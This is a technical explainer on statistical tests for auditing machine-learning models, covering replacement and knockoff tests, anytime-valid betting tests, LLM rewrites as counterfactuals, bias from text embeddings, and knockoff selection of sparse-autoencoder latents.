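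If Q matched the true distribution of A given C exactly, the real A would be just one more draw from Q, so a test at the 5% level would flag at most 5% of inputs, however heavily the model relied on A. Suppose a hiring model gives an applicant 71 points as a man and 64 as a woman. If half of the applicants with the same record are women, half of the redraws for a man also score 71, and his p-value is about 0.5. If only 2% are women, a test for low scores would give a woman a p-value of about 0.02. The IRT therefore detects parts that are both influential and unusual under Q. For gender, it is better to change the gender field and compare the two scores. The IRT is more useful for parts with no obvious opposite, such as a patch of an image.

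The second test from Burns and colleagues, the One-Shot Feature Test (OSFT), draws only one replacement for each part, because running an image generator thousands of times per patch would take too much computation. It subtracts the new statistic from t and applies the knockoff+ filter to the differences. If a part does not matter, its difference is as likely to be negative as positive.

### When the guarantee holds

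The knockoff+ filter needs the signs of the null differences to be independent. But all the differences for one input share the same t, so a high t makes most of them positive. Zhang showed that this kind of shared noise can push the FDR towards one half. Burns and colleagues prove that the OSFT controls the FDR when the differences are independent. For many independent inputs with up to N parts each, they prove only that the FDR is at most Nα. That bound is too loose to help in their image experiment, which had 222 patches in 50 images. At least one image must have had five or more patches, so at α = 0.2 the bound is at least 1.

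The IRT has a better guarantee because the Benjamini–Hochberg correction also controls the false discovery rate under many kinds of positive dependence between the p-values. A stricter version, Benjamini–Yekutieli, controls it under any dependence.

Burns and colleagues also ran simulations where they knew which features mattered. Each feature had a 30% chance of coming from a normal distribution centred on 4, and otherwise came from Q. One model was a neural network trained to add up the absolute values of 25 features. The other was a discontinuous model with 100 features in 50 pairs. Its output jumped whenever both features in a pair were at least 3 in absolute value. The table gives the results of the one-sided tests at a target FDR of 0.2.

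| Features | Model | IRT: FDR | IRT: power | OSFT: FDR | OSFT: power |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | Neural network | 0.139 | 98% | 0.212 | 96% |
| Independent | Discontinuous | 0.002 | 39% | 0.006 | 84% |
| Correlated | Neural network | 0.129 | 72% | 0.142 | 61% |
| Correlated | Discontinuous | 0.000 | 0% | 0.073 | 2.5% |

The FDR was at most slightly above its target, but power varied widely. The 39% is probably due to the number of redraws. With K = 100, no p-value can be below 1/101, so the correction selects no features unless about 5% of them reach that minimum. Only about 8% of the features mattered in this simulation.

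More redraws would not have helped much with the correlated features, because a replacement test has no power when the replacement has the same effect on the model as the original. For these features, Q was centred on a weighted sum of the earlier features, and for most of them this sum was usually larger than 3 in absolute value. Most replacements therefore passed the model's threshold, as the original had, and the output stayed the same.

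### A patch of sky

Burns and colleagues applied the OSFT to Inception v3, an image classifier. They drew boxes around objects and pieces of background in 50 photographs, and filled each box using an inpainting model, a network trained to fill holes in images. At a target FDR of 0.2, the test selected 72 of the 222 patches. Most of the selections made sense, but in one photograph of an airship, the test selected a patch of empty sky as well as the airship. The classifier gave the original photograph a 0.970 probability of showing an airship. Replacing the airship reduced this to 0.052, and replacing the patch of sky reduced it to 0.811.

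The inpainting model had filled the sky with something unrealistic, and the classifier reacted to that. Correcting for multiple testing can't prevent this kind of error. Under the replacement null, the sky is arguably a true finding, because the output does differ from what Q produces. The finding is false only if it is read as a claim that the classifier uses the sky. The auditor can catch such errors by looking at the replacements, which is an advantage over methods that return only a score. Burns and colleagues also suggest using a second model to filter out unrealistic replacements. The results were also somewhat sensitive to the exact position of the boxes. When the researchers shifted automatically chosen boxes by one pixel vertically and one horizontally, two runs agreed on only about 75% of the patches that either had selected.

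The text experiment used two copies of BERT, a language model trained to predict missing words. One classified film reviews as positive or negative, and the other supplied replacement words. The OSFT tested 95,518 words in 1,000 reviews at a target FDR of 0.15 and selected about 4% of the words, including "terrible", "disappointed" and "pleased".

Testing one word at a time fails when several words carry the same information, just as knockoffs fail with duplicate columns. If a reference letter uses "she" four times and the auditor masks one, the language model will put "she" back. The auditor needs a way to change all the words that indicate gender together.

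### From pixels to named concepts

Teneggi and Sulam test concepts that the user names in words. They split an image classifier into an encoder, which turns the image into an embedding (a vector of numbers that stands in for it), and a final stage that computes the class scores. A vision-language model, trained on images with captions, supplies a vector for each concept's name. The inner product of this vector with the embedding measures how much of the concept the image contains. With A as the amount of one concept and R as the score for one class, there are three null hypotheses:

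- Global: R is independent of A across images.
- Global conditional: R is independent of A given the amounts of all the other concepts on the list.
- Local conditional: for a particular image, once a few other concepts are fixed at their observed amounts, also fixing A does not change the distribution of R.

Only the local test queries the model again. The auditor draws embeddings that match the fixed amounts, some with A fixed and some without, and runs the final stage on them. Both sets of embeddings are artificial, so any sampler flaw that affects both equally will cancel out. Such flaws don't cancel out in the OSFT because it compares a real image with an artificial one.

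### Testing by betting

Teneggi and Sulam's tests process the data one case at a time and can stop as soon as the evidence is strong enough. Ordinary p-values do not allow this, because checking them repeatedly raises the false alarm rate. If an auditor runs an ordinary 5% test at ten evenly spaced points in the data and stops at the first significant result, the false alarm rate is about 19%.

In testing by betting, the auditor starts with a wealth of 1 and bets against the null hypothesis in every round. The bets must be fair, meaning that if the null hypothesis is true, the auditor neither gains nor loses on average. After round t, the wealth is

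Kₜ = Kₜ₋₁ × (1 + vₜ × κₜ)

where vₜ is the fraction staked and κₜ is the payoff, between −1 and 1. The auditor rejects the null hypothesis at level α if the wealth ever reaches 1/α, which is 20 at the 5% level.

Suppose an auditor suspects that a hiring model marks an applicant down for belonging to a women's football club. In each round, a sampler writes two new versions of the application. Both keep the applicant's work experience, but only one is required to keep the club, while the other may list any hobby that is common among such applicants. If fixing the club does not change the distribution of scores, either version is equally likely to score lower. The auditor stakes half their wealth on the version with the club scoring lower, so a win multiplies the wealth by 1.5 and a loss by 0.5. If the auditor loses only the third round, the wealth goes

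1.5, 2.25, 1.13, 1.69, 2.53, 3.80, 5.70, 8.54, 12.8, 19.2, 28.8

and the auditor can reject the null hypothesis after round 11.

The false alarm rate is at most 5% because fair bets keep the expected wealth at 1, whatever rule the auditor uses for stopping. If the auditor stops when the wealth reaches 20, the probability of reaching it is at most 1 in 20, because a higher probability would push the expected wealth above 1. One divided by the highest wealth so far is therefore an anytime-valid p-value, which the auditor can check after every round. In the example, it is 0.052 after round 10 and 0.035 after round 11. The auditor gets a larger p-value in exchange for this flexibility. An ordinary test, with the number of rounds fixed at 11 in advance, would have given 0.006 for ten wins.

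The wealth is an e-value, a non-negative number whose expected value under the null hypothesis is at most 1. *Real-time Program Evaluation using Anytime-valid Rank Tests* (2025) explains that the product of independent e-values is also an e-value, so auditors can combine separate audits by multiplying their e-values.

*Time-sensitive anytime-valid testing* (2026) proves that any betting strategy gives a valid test if it uses only past rounds to choose the next bet. A bad strategy still has little power, though. If the version with the club scores lower 75% of the time, staking half the wealth each round brings it to 20 in about 23 rounds. If it scores lower only 60% of the time, the same stake loses money in the long run, while staking a fifth reaches 20 in about 150 rounds. Teneggi and Sulam learn both the stake and the payoff function from earlier rounds. They also rank concepts by how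 quickly the test rejects, since stronger effects take fewer rounds, but they don't guarantee that the ranking is correct.

When testing several concepts, they control the FDR with the rule that Ren and Barber use for averaged knockoff scores. With 20 concepts at the 5% level, the first concept must reach a wealth of 400, the second 200 and the third 133.

In one experiment, Teneggi and Sulam trained a network to count coloured digits in artificial images. The number of red threes depended on the number of green fives, but only in images that also contained orange threes. The local test nearly always detected that green fives mattered for the predicted number of red threes when there were orange threes, and it kept the false alarm rate under control when there were none. A saliency map highlighted only the red threes, which the paper presents as a limitation of saliency maps. But a network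 that counts red threes correctly has no need to look at green fives. The test rejects because images with different numbers of green fives tend to contain different numbers of red threes. This shows that the output depends statistically on green fives, but the saliency map may be the better guide to what the network uses.

The evidence from photographs is mixed. On animal pictures, Teneggi and Sulam tested eight vision-language models with 20 attributes per species, half of which the species has. The species had 65% of the ten attributes that the global test ranked highest and 57% of the ten that the global conditional test ranked highest, while a random choice would give 50%. The local test did much better on photographs of birds, with an F1 score of 0.93 (F1 combines missed and false findings, and its maximum is 1). However, human annotators had recorded the birds' attributes, so that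 test did not depend on the model's own measure of each concept. All these tests except the global one also depend on samplers that the researchers had to estimate from data.

### Language models as samplers

Language models can now rewrite a whole text to change one attribute. For example, an auditor could ask for a reference letter about a woman to be rewritten as one about a man, with everything else unchanged. The auditor has to define "everything else". *LIBERTy* (2026), a benchmark for explanation methods, distinguishes confounders, which influence both A and the text, from mediators, which A influences. Under one of its prompts, the rewriter must not change the confounders, and under another it must hold all other concepts fixed. Deciding whether the rewritten letter should still mention maternity leave is the same as deciding whether to include maternity leave in C.

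*Counterfactual Test-Time Augmentation for Shortcut Removal in Language Models* (2026) uses a second language model to judge each rewrite. A program then checks, among other things, that the gender markers match the intended change and that the rewrite is between 0.75 and 1.30 times as long as the original. These checks catch failed edits, but a rewrite that also corrected the spelling could pass all of them.

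Such side effects can be large. *RATE* (Reber, Richardson and colleagues, 2024) studied reward models, which score a language model's answers during training. The researchers added typos to film reviews beginning with a vowel and measured how much the initial vowel affected the score. The true effect should be about zero. One review with typos scored −7.6. GPT-4o rewrote it to start with a consonant but also fixed the typos, and the score rose to −5.6. Comparing the two scores would suggest that the initial vowel lowers the score by 2 points.

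Their solution is to rewrite the text twice. They had GPT-4o rewrite the new version so that it started with a vowel again, then compared the two rewrites. The second rewrite also scored −5.6, and neither contained the typos, so the estimated effect was zero. Across the whole dataset, adding more typos moved the estimate from single rewrites further from zero, while the estimate from double rewrites stayed close to it.

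The method assumes that rewriting has the same side effects in both directions and that these add to the effect of A on the score. The first assumption is doubtful for gender. If the rewriter made letters about women warmer and letters about men more assertive, double rewriting would count the difference in tone as an effect of gender.

Double rewriting also measures the effect of A on text that a language model has rewritten, which may differ from the text the audited model normally receives. Liu (2026), in *A Distribution-Free Framework for Rewrite-Based Human-text Detection via Knockoff Filtering*, uses this difference to identify human writing. The method treats a rewrite as a knockoff of the original text. The two are exchangeable if

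P(text) × K(rewrite | text) = P(rewrite) × K(text | rewrite)

where P is the distribution of the language model that wrote the original and K is the rewriting process. Human text does not come from P, and rewriting moves it towards the way language models write. At a target FDR of 20%, the most powerful version picked out more than 80% of the human texts. An auditor who used rewrites as knockoffs of human-written letters would therefore violate the swap property. Even for machine-written text, exchangeability held only approximately. Before a correction, that version's score was positive for about 30% of such texts instead of half.

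Light editing leaves fainter traces than writing from scratch. *AI Writers Have a Consistent Stylometric Footprint, but AI Editors Do Not* (Shan, Lee and Hao, 2026) analysed 273,420 machine edits of human texts. Simple measures of style, such as vocabulary diversity, were much worse at identifying edited text than fully generated text. Neural detectors were much better at recognising edits, so an audited language model may detect them too.

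Rewriting every text with the same model does not make the texts uniform either. In *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models*, Sun, Yin and colleagues (2025) trained a classifier that identified with 97.1% accuracy which of five chatbots had written a text. Accuracy remained above 90% when another model rephrased or translated the texts.

### What to compare an edit with

Some researchers look for large effects instead of using a null distribution. In *Would This Change Your Answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) have a language model investigate odd behaviour by editing prompts and sampling 30 responses to each version. In one case, Gemma misstated the range of a programming function in 26 of 30 responses. After the investigator renamed the function's parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", Gemma made this error in 1 of 30. The researchers count an edit as effective if it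 changes the rate of the behaviour by at least 50 percentage points, and as ineffective if the change is at most 15. Sampling noise alone would produce a 50-point change less than once in 1,000 edits. The lower threshold is less reliable, since an edit with a true effect of 25 points would count as ineffective about one time in five.

Language models also change their answers when the wording changes in ways that should not matter, so a test must rule this out as well as sampling noise. Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026), in *Compared to What?*, swapped the patient's gender in 919 medical exam questions, and DeepSeek-R1 changed its answer to 14.9% of them. When they instead paraphrased one sentence, it changed 14.1% of its answers. They therefore propose paraphrases as the baseline. A paraphrase should change about as many words as the edit under test, since longer paraphrases change more answers.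 The same comparison would suit experiments that insert an evaluation cue into a prompt.

Yang and colleagues then reanalysed a study that had found language models sensitive to gender and writing style in medical advice. In 14 of 24 combinations of edit, question and model, the effect exceeded sampling noise, but in 12 of these 14 it was no larger than the effect of a paraphrase. Overall, only 5 of 120 tests against the paraphrase baseline were significant, and none of the five involved gender. Yang and colleagues note that a paraphrase may change the meaning slightly, which makes the tests conservative.

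Counting changed answers can also miss a bias that has a consistent direction. A gender swap might change 14% of answers, always to a woman's disadvantage, when paraphrasing changes the same share at random. Yang and colleagues therefore also estimate the direction of the effect. They asked two Qwen3 models whether short biographies described a professor or a nurse. Making the person a woman lowered the log-odds of "professor" by about 0.5. This effect was highly significant but rarely changed the answer, because the log-odds varied between biographies with a standard deviation of 15 to 20.

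## Conditioning on an embedding of a text or image

In many audits of past decisions, the auditor has to hold fixed a text or an image, such as an application letter or an X-ray. A CRT then requires the distribution of A given the letter, and the GCM requires predictions of A and R from it. Nobody can write down a distribution given a raw string of characters, and shuffling within groups fails because every letter is different. Auditors usually pass each letter through a pretrained encoder and run an ordinary test that conditions on the embedding instead of the letter. One widely used encoder turns any paragraph into 384 numbers.

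Embedding A or R this way can only cost power, whereas embedding C can make the test raise false alarms about nearly every model.

### Embedding A or R

If R is independent of A given C, then so is anything computed from R. Therefore, if the embedding of R depends on A given C, so does R. An auditor may still miss a dependence if the embedding leaves out the relevant information. For example, if a language model writes warmer reference letters for men, an encoder that records what a letter is about but not how warm it is will hide the difference.

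Simnacher, Xu and colleagues (2024) prove this for images in *Deep Nonparametric Conditional Independence Tests for Images* and work out how the auditor may train the encoder. The auditor can safely train it on other data or on a part of the record that the test does not use. The auditor may even use the tested images and their values of C, as long as training does not use R, the other tested variable. An encoder that learned to predict R from the tested images could memorise which value of R goes with each image, and the test would then find a dependence that the encoder had created.

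Their simulations used brain scans from the UK Biobank, a large health study. C was a short list of up to 15 numbers, such as age, sex and head size, and needed no embedding. The researchers generated an artificial trait from C alone in half of the settings, and from C and 139 measurements that one program extracts from a scan in the other half. They tested for a link between scan and trait using other embeddings of the scan. The choice of embedding did not significantly affect the false alarm rate, but it greatly affected power. A nearest-neighbour test had good power with measurements from a similar program. With an embedding from a network that other researchers had trained to compress scans, its power fell almost to the 5% significance level. Two other tests still detected nearly every dependence with that embedding in the largest samples.

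The false alarm rate depended mainly on the test. A standard regression test that adjusted for C only linearly gave too many false alarms above about 1,500 cases when the true relationship was curved. A kernel-based test, which relies on a large-sample approximation, gave too many below about 1,100 cases. An auditor with a short C therefore doesn't have to embed it, but still has to model its effects correctly.

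### What an embedding of C leaves out

Thams and Lundborg (2026), in *Embedding-Bias in Conditional Independence Testing*, give the example of an online discussion in which C is a post, A is the politeness of a reply to it, and R is the votes the reply receives. The encoder represents the post's topic well but loses the opinion the post expresses.

Suppose that half of the posts on some topic express a mild opinion and half a provocative one. Under mild posts, 80% of replies are polite and 80% of all replies gain votes. Under provocative posts, both figures are 20%. Politeness makes no difference to votes under either kind of post, so the null hypothesis is true. But an auditor who knows only the topic will find that 68% of polite replies gain votes, against 32% of the others. Because the opinion is lost, the auditor is comparing figures pooled across mild and provocative posts, just as the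 made-up company's figures were pooled across departments.

Simnacher and colleagues, whose work on summaries of parliamentary speeches came up earlier, state when an embedding is good enough. Write ψ(C) for the embedding of C. It is sufficient if at least one of the following holds:

- Once ψ(C) is known, the rest of C says nothing more about A.
- Once ψ(C) is known, the rest of C says nothing more about R, or about the embedding of R if the test uses one.

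To see why one is enough, take the first condition. Under the null hypothesis, R adds nothing to what C says about A, so

P(A | R, C) = P(A | C) = P(A | ψ(C))

The last expression depends on the text only through its embedding. Knowing R therefore doesn't improve the prediction of A once ψ(C) is known, so if the null hypothesis holds given the text, it also holds given the embedding. The same argument works with A and R exchanged. Embedding R first makes the second condition easier to meet, because ψ(C) then has to keep only the information in C about that embedding.

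Some tests check only averages. The PCM, as Simnacher and colleagues use it, asks whether R improves the prediction of the average of A. For such a test it is enough that the embedding is mean-sufficient:

E[A | C] = E[A | ψ(C)]

This is a weaker requirement when A is continuous. If A is a category such as gender, the share of women at each value of C determines the whole distribution, so the two conditions are equivalent. In principle, a single number, the probability that the writer is a woman, would then be a sufficient embedding of an application letter. But the auditor has to estimate this probability from the text, which is difficult.

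Simnacher and colleagues accept that no learned embedding will satisfy either condition exactly. An embedding is adequate if the part it misses is small compared with 1/√n, so one that is adequate for 1,000 cases may be inadequate for 100,000.

The auditor also cannot confirm from the data that the embedding is sufficient. Both conditions are themselves conditional independence hypotheses, so Shah and Peters' impossibility theorem applies to them too. A better model of the text can reveal information that the embedding missed, but failing to find any does not prove that the embedding is sufficient.

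An embedding that loses information can also hide a real dependence. In one of Thams and Lundborg's examples, A and C are independent coin flips and R records whether they differ. Anyone who knows C can work out R from A, but A and R look independent if the embedding drops C.

### How often insufficient embeddings raise false alarms

To measure the effect on false alarms, Simnacher and colleagues took real speeches from the German parliament, along with summaries by the language model Gemma 4, and replaced the speakers' attributes with artificial ones. They computed a score from one embedding of each speech and generated A from that score alone, so the null hypothesis was true. They then ran the PCM at the 5% level with various embeddings of the speech as the conditioning set. They ran each setting 50 times, so the false alarm rates have a standard error of about 3 percentage points.

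When the conditioning set included the embedding that had generated A, the false alarm rate for a yes-or-no A was at most 12%, and most results were compatible with 5%. In one series, A was generated from the Qwen embedding model, and the test conditioned on three other embeddings instead. The false alarm rate was 6% with 1,000 speeches, 48% with 5,000 and 86% with 10,000. Adding a fourth embedding, from a network trained to predict A from the speech, reduced the rate with 10,000 speeches to 38%.

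Leaving out an embedding did not always do this much harm. When A came from another model, Jina, and the test conditioned on everything except Jina's embedding, the false alarm rate stayed at or below about 13% for yes-or-no and five-category attributes. The other embeddings evidently contained most of the information in Jina's. An auditor could not have told from the encoders alone which of the two cases applied.

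Combining several embeddings is therefore sensible, but it reduces the test's power. In the Jina series with 1,000 speeches, the test detected a real dependence in every run when it used only the embeddings that had generated A, but in no more than about 10% of runs when it used any larger or different set.

Simnacher and colleagues recommend running such a simulation on the auditor's own texts before the real test. A high false alarm rate in the simulation is a good reason not to go on to the real test. A low rate is weaker evidence that the test will work, because the artificial A depends on the text only through an embedding the auditor already has, while gender may show in details that no available encoder records. The false alarm rate can also keep rising with n, so a low rate at one sample size is little evidence about larger samples.

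Even with a sufficient embedding, the test can raise false alarms if the auditor predicts A and R from it badly. Thams and Lundborg used the encoder with 384 numbers in a simulation where what it missed should have caused no bias. With ordinary regression, the false alarm rate was 51% with 500 posts and 22% with 1,000, and it stayed between 7% and 10% from 2,000 posts upwards. Ridge regression, which shrinks the coefficients to reduce noise, instead removed too little of the predictable variation in both A and R. With 10,000 posts and a sufficient embedding of 1,152 numbers, the test raised a false alarm 73% of the time.

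Schulte, Rügamer and Nagler (2025), in *Adjustment for Confounding using Pre-Trained Representations*, study which regression methods suit such embeddings. They show that the usual simplifying assumptions, that only a few coordinates matter or that their effects add up, are unrealistic here, partly because the coordinates have no fixed meaning. Rotating an embedding preserves all its information, but a quantity that depended on one coordinate may then depend on all of them. Schulte et al. argue that neural networks are largely insensitive to this problem and can learn quickly when the task has a simple underlying structure.

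### The size of the bias

Thams and Lundborg derive an exact formula for the false dependence that an embedding creates. Their test is closely related to the GCM. The auditor predicts A and R from ψ(C) and computes the correlation between the two residuals.

The residual of A has two parts:

A − E[A | ψ(C)] = (A − E[A | C]) + (E[A | C] − E[A | ψ(C)])

The first part is what even the full text cannot predict. The second is what the text could predict but the embedding misses. The residual of R splits in the same way, so the product of the two residuals has four terms. For any given text, the unpredictable part of A averages zero while the missed part of R is a fixed number, so their product averages zero. The same is true with A and R exchanged. Under the null hypothesis, the product of the two unpredictable parts also averages zero. Only the product of the missed parts remains, and its average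 is

λ × (standard deviation of A's missed part) × (standard deviation of R's missed part)

where λ is the correlation between the missed parts. Now let m_A be the share of the variance of A's residual that comes from its missed part, and m_R the same share for R. (Statisticians call such a share a partial R², where the R has nothing to do with the response.) Dividing by the standard deviations of the two residuals gives the size of the residual correlation under the null hypothesis:

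ρ = |λ| × √(m_A × m_R)

The square root is the geometric mean of the two shares.

In the discussion example, an auditor who knows only the topic predicts that 50% of replies will be polite. With the full post, the auditor would predict 80% or 20%. The missed part is 0.3 or −0.3, with a variance of 0.09, and the whole residual has a variance of 0.25, so m_A is 0.09/0.25 = 0.36. m_R is also 0.36. The missed part is the same for both, so λ is 1 and the false correlation is 0.36.

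The formula shows that the embedding does not have to be sufficient for this test. There is no bias if the embedding keeps enough of the post to determine the average of A or the average of R, or if it misses one aspect of the post that affects only politeness and an unrelated aspect that affects only votes. But like the GCM, the test misses dependences that cancel out.

As the sample grows, the standard error shrinks but the bias remains, so even a small bias pushes the ordinary test's false alarm rate towards 100%. Suppose an aspect of the text that the embedding misses accounts for 3% of the residual variance in both A and R. With 10,000 cases, the bias is 0.03 and the standard error is about 0.01, so a test at the 5% level would give a false alarm about 85% of the time.

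### A test that allows for the bias

λ can't exceed 1 in size, so under the null hypothesis ρ is at most √(m_A × m_R). Thams and Lundborg ask the auditor to state in advance an upper limit for this quantity, which they call a tolerance. Their robust test then computes the p-value as if the true correlation were equal to the tolerance instead of zero. If the tolerance is large enough, the false alarm rate stays at or below its level in large samples, whatever λ is.

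The auditor can express the tolerance in terms of prediction error. Suppose they assume that, for both A and R, the best prediction from the embedding has a mean squared error at most 10% larger than that of the best prediction from the text. Each share is then at most 1 − 1/1.1, or about 0.091, and so is the tolerance.

Suppose the observed residual correlation is 0.12 with a standard error of 0.02. With a tolerance of zero, the correlation is six standard errors above the limit, and the p-value is below 0.00000001. With a tolerance of 0.091, it is only about 1.45 standard errors above the limit, and the p-value is about 0.07. An assumption about the encoder that sounds quite demanding is therefore enough to make a highly significant result non-significant. Thams and Lundborg suggest also reporting the smallest tolerance at which the test no longer rejects at the 5% level, here about 0.087.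 Readers can then judge whether the encoder might be that bad.

This protection makes real dependence harder to detect. In a simulation with 1,000 cases and a sufficient embedding, the ordinary test detected a weak dependence 90% of the time, while the robust test with a tolerance of 0.1 detected it 4% of the time. A larger sample would not have helped, because a correlation below the tolerance never counts as evidence. But the tolerance can also be too small. When the researchers set it to half the true value and the missed parts were perfectly correlated, the false alarm rate was again too high.

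The auditor cannot determine the right tolerance from the data, because that would require the best possible predictions from the full text. A second, richer encoder can provide a lower limit. If adding it improves the predictions of both A and R, the first encoder must have missed at least that much. This limit can be too low to be useful. Thams and Lundborg ran a test on newsgroup posts with artificial A and R, in which the second encoder contained everything the first had missed. The true value was 0.109, but the typical estimate was zero at every sample size up to 10,000, because the errors from fitting 768 more coefficients outweighed the gain in information.

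A better option is to train a model on separate data to predict A and R from the text, and to add only those predictions to the embedding. Each prediction is one number, so it adds almost no fitting error. Accurate predictions capture everything the encoder missed, but if they are inaccurate, the auditor still has only a lower limit.

### Text for which the null hypothesis is exactly true

Thams and Lundborg also built a dataset of real posts and generated text in which they knew the right answer. They gave 3,000 newsgroup posts to Qwen3-1.7B, a small open language model. In one call, the model wrote a comment on the post in the voice of a randomly chosen persona, such as a sceptical or enthusiastic reader. In a separate call, it summarised the same post for a newsletter. A was the comment's sentiment score, and R was the summary's. The two calls shared only the post and the model, so A and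 R were independent given the post.

They treat the model's weights as fixed, so they consider this independence exact whatever data the model was trained on. Simnacher and colleagues hold that memorised training data can make the null hypothesis false, so the two groups disagree about what a rejection on generated text can mean.

The correlation between A and R was 0.516 before any adjustment, because cheerful posts tend to produce cheerful comments and summaries. Conditioning on the 384-number embedding reduced it to 0.215, and conditioning on the 768-number one reduced it to 0.232. Both values should have been zero. With 3,000 posts, the standard error of such a correlation is about 0.02, so the ordinary test strongly rejected the null hypothesis, even though it was true.

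Conditioning on the generator's own internal states did no better, even though the model wrote both texts from them. The researchers averaged the last layer's activations over the whole prompt and kept between 64 and 768 principal components, the directions in which these averages vary most. A correlation of about the same size remained for every number of components they tried. The averaging may discard information that the model can still reach by attending to individual words, or 3,000 posts may be too few to learn how A and R depend on the activations. The experiment cannot distinguish these explanations, but either would also be a problem for an auditor who used activations as C.

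The robust test worked only with knowledge that an auditor would not normally have. With the tolerance set to the true bias, its false alarm rate was close to 5% and it had nearly as much power as a test that conditioned on the post itself. Someone who knew how much the embedding misses but not λ would set the tolerance to the true value of √(m_A × m_R). With that tolerance, the test never raised a false alarm but detected only the strongest dependences. With half that tolerance, it raised false alarms almost as often as the ordinary test.

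### Repeated draws from the same source

The researchers knew the true bias because they had asked the model for 20 more comments and 20 more summaries for every post. Two texts that the model writes independently about the same post can resemble each other only because of the post. The covariance between their scores therefore equals the variance of E[R | C], which is the part of the variance in R that the post explains. This can be calculated without representing the post as numbers.

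In the discussion example, two replies to the same post both gain votes 34% of the time, whereas two unrelated replies would both do so 25% of the time. The difference of 0.09 is the variance that comes from the post. The topic explains none of this variance, so the embedding misses all of it, and m_R = 0.09/0.25 = 0.36 as before. The covariance between the politeness of one reply and the votes of the other is also 0.09, so the auditor can calculate that λ is 1. Together, these values predict a false correlation of 0.36, which is all of the correlation the auditor observed.

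In the experiment with Qwen3-1.7B, λ was between 0.64 and 0.72, depending on the embedding. The formula's prediction came within 0.006 of the average residual correlation for every embedding.

Existing records sometimes contain several replies to the same text. Thams and Lundborg analysed 49,050 replies to 18,743 comments in a Reddit forum where people invite others to change their minds. Because each comment had several replies, they could hold the comment fixed without embedding it, by subtracting the comment's average politeness and score from those of each reply. The remaining correlation between politeness and score was 0.094. Conditioning on embeddings instead gave values between 0.062 and 0.072, closer to the result with no adjustment, so the bias made a real association look weaker. When they calculated this bias from the repeated replies, they predicted a value of 0.072 for the encoder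 that outputs 384 numbers, which matched the observed value.

Auditors could use the same approach when many cases share one text. If C is a job advertisement, they can compare applicants who answered the same advertisement and skip the embedding. An applicant's own letter is harder because it occurs only once in the record. An auditor who can query the model can obtain many scores for the letter, but the applicant's gender is the same in every draw, so m_A remains unknown. The scores put an upper limit on m_R, and since neither |λ| nor m_A can exceed 1, the bias is at most √m_R. This limit is useful only if m_R is tiny, as a share of 1% still allows a false correlation of 0.1. If the model gives a letter the same score every time, the limit is useless, because the scores contain no sampling noise and the auditor cannot rule out that the letter determines everything the embedding fails to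 predict.

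## Knockoffs on features inside a language model

The information an auditor worries about often has no input field. For example, a prompt has no field that states whether it is a test, and a model can infer gender from a football club without receiving a gender column. If the model represents such information, it does so in its activations, the numbers that each layer passes to the next, so an auditor can look for A among features of the activations.

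Single neurons are poor features to test because many respond to several unrelated things. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second network that learns to rebuild each activation vector as a weighted sum of a few directions from a long list. Each direction is called a latent, and its weight, or activation, is never negative and is usually zero. Researchers label a latent by reading the texts that activate it most.

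One SAE can have tens of thousands of latents. Testing 24,576 of them at the 5% level would give about 1,200 false alarms even if none mattered. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (Moghadasi and Ghaderi, 2026) tested that many in GPT-2 small, an early language model, to find which latents differ when the model fails a task. Each of 300 prompts described one person giving something to another, and the model had to name the recipient. After a strict correction for multiple testing, 146 latents were significant. The top one, labeled "cryptographic keys", was 56 times more active on failures. But the object handed over was "the keys" in 45 prompts, and the model failed 42 of those and only 19 of the other 255. Without the 45 prompts, five latents were significant. Some of the drop is due to lower power, since only 19 failures remained, but most of the 146 were probably just responding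 to the word "keys".

Shuffling the labels of the texts has the same limitation. *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* (2026) compared two groups of texts and found that the largest difference in any latent was 31.55. Across 200 shuffles, the largest difference averaged 1.43. Comparing maxima accounts for the number of latents, but the null hypothesis is still unconditional. Knockoffs also condition on the other latents, which helps if those latents record the confounder.

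### A study of 512 latents

In *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?*, Enkhbayar (2025) applied knockoffs to Pythia-70M, a small open language model, and ran it on 4,096 sentences from film reviews that people had labelled positive or negative. The SAE for layer 3 has 32,768 latents, and Enkhbayar kept the 512 with the highest average activation so that sentences would outnumber latents. He made normally distributed copies of these, then fitted a logistic regression with an L1 penalty (the lasso for yes-or-no outcomes) to the 512 latents and their 512 copies. W was the difference between the absolute coefficients of a latent and its copy. At q = 0.1, the knockoff+ filter set a threshold of 0.158 and selected 129 latents.

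The paper concludes that about a quarter of the 512 latents carry real information about sentiment and that the rest are noise or spurious. It also says researchers can report that at most 10% of the 129 selected latents are false discoveries, although controlling the FDR limits only the average proportion of false discoveries over repetitions. The work is presented as the first application of model-X knockoffs to mechanistic interpretability, the study of how networks work internally. But *Statistically Significant Concept-based Explanation of Image Classifiers via Model Knockoffs* (Xu, Fukuchi and colleagues, 2023) had already used knockoffs to select among concepts learned from images.

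### Prediction instead of use

In this study, R is the human label. Pythia-70M did not classify the reviews, and deleting every layer after layer 3 would leave all 512 values of W unchanged. The result can therefore show that latents predict sentiment, but not that the model uses them. Enkhbayar acknowledges that the association need not be causal, yet also describes the method as finding features that are computationally relevant to behaviour. Teneggi and Sulam avoid this problem by using the classifier's own output as R. They point out that tests on the true label can miss spurious correlations that the classifier has learned.

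C is the other 511 latents, so the hypotheses depend on which latents Enkhbayar kept. Suppose one of the 32,256 discarded latents responds to sarcasm, and a kept latent responds to quotation marks. The filter may select the quotation-mark latent because it correlates with the sarcasm latent. Discarding latents without looking at the labels doesn't break the FDR guarantee, but it changes what a finding means. The choice of latents also favours those that are active on many texts, whereas a latent for an evaluation cue or a hazardous fact would probably be active on few.

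The 383 latents the filter did not select are not necessarily noise. If two latents both respond to praise, the filter may select neither, as with duplicate columns. Using the same s for all the copies also limited the method's power.

### Whether the error rate holds

One of the selected latents was active on only 5.2% of sentences, so about 95% of its column is exactly zero. A normally distributed copy is almost never exactly zero and is often negative. The two are easy to tell apart, so the swap property fails. Barber and colleagues bound the FDR using an estimated KL divergence, which is infinite here, so their bound allows any FDR. According to the paper's introduction, the method does not assume normality, but the abstract mentions a "Gaussian surrogate" for the distribution of the latents.

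The actual FDR may still be close to 10%. Fan, Gao and colleagues (2025) prove in *Asymptotic FDR Control with Model-X Knockoffs* that normally distributed copies can work in large samples even when the features aren't normally distributed, if W depends only on means and covariances. For example, W could compare how strongly a feature and its copy correlate with R. The correlation is calculated from a sum over many cases, which is roughly normal whatever the feature's distribution, and the copies match its mean and variance. On HIV mutation data, where the features are categorical, the FDR almost always stayed near its 20% target.

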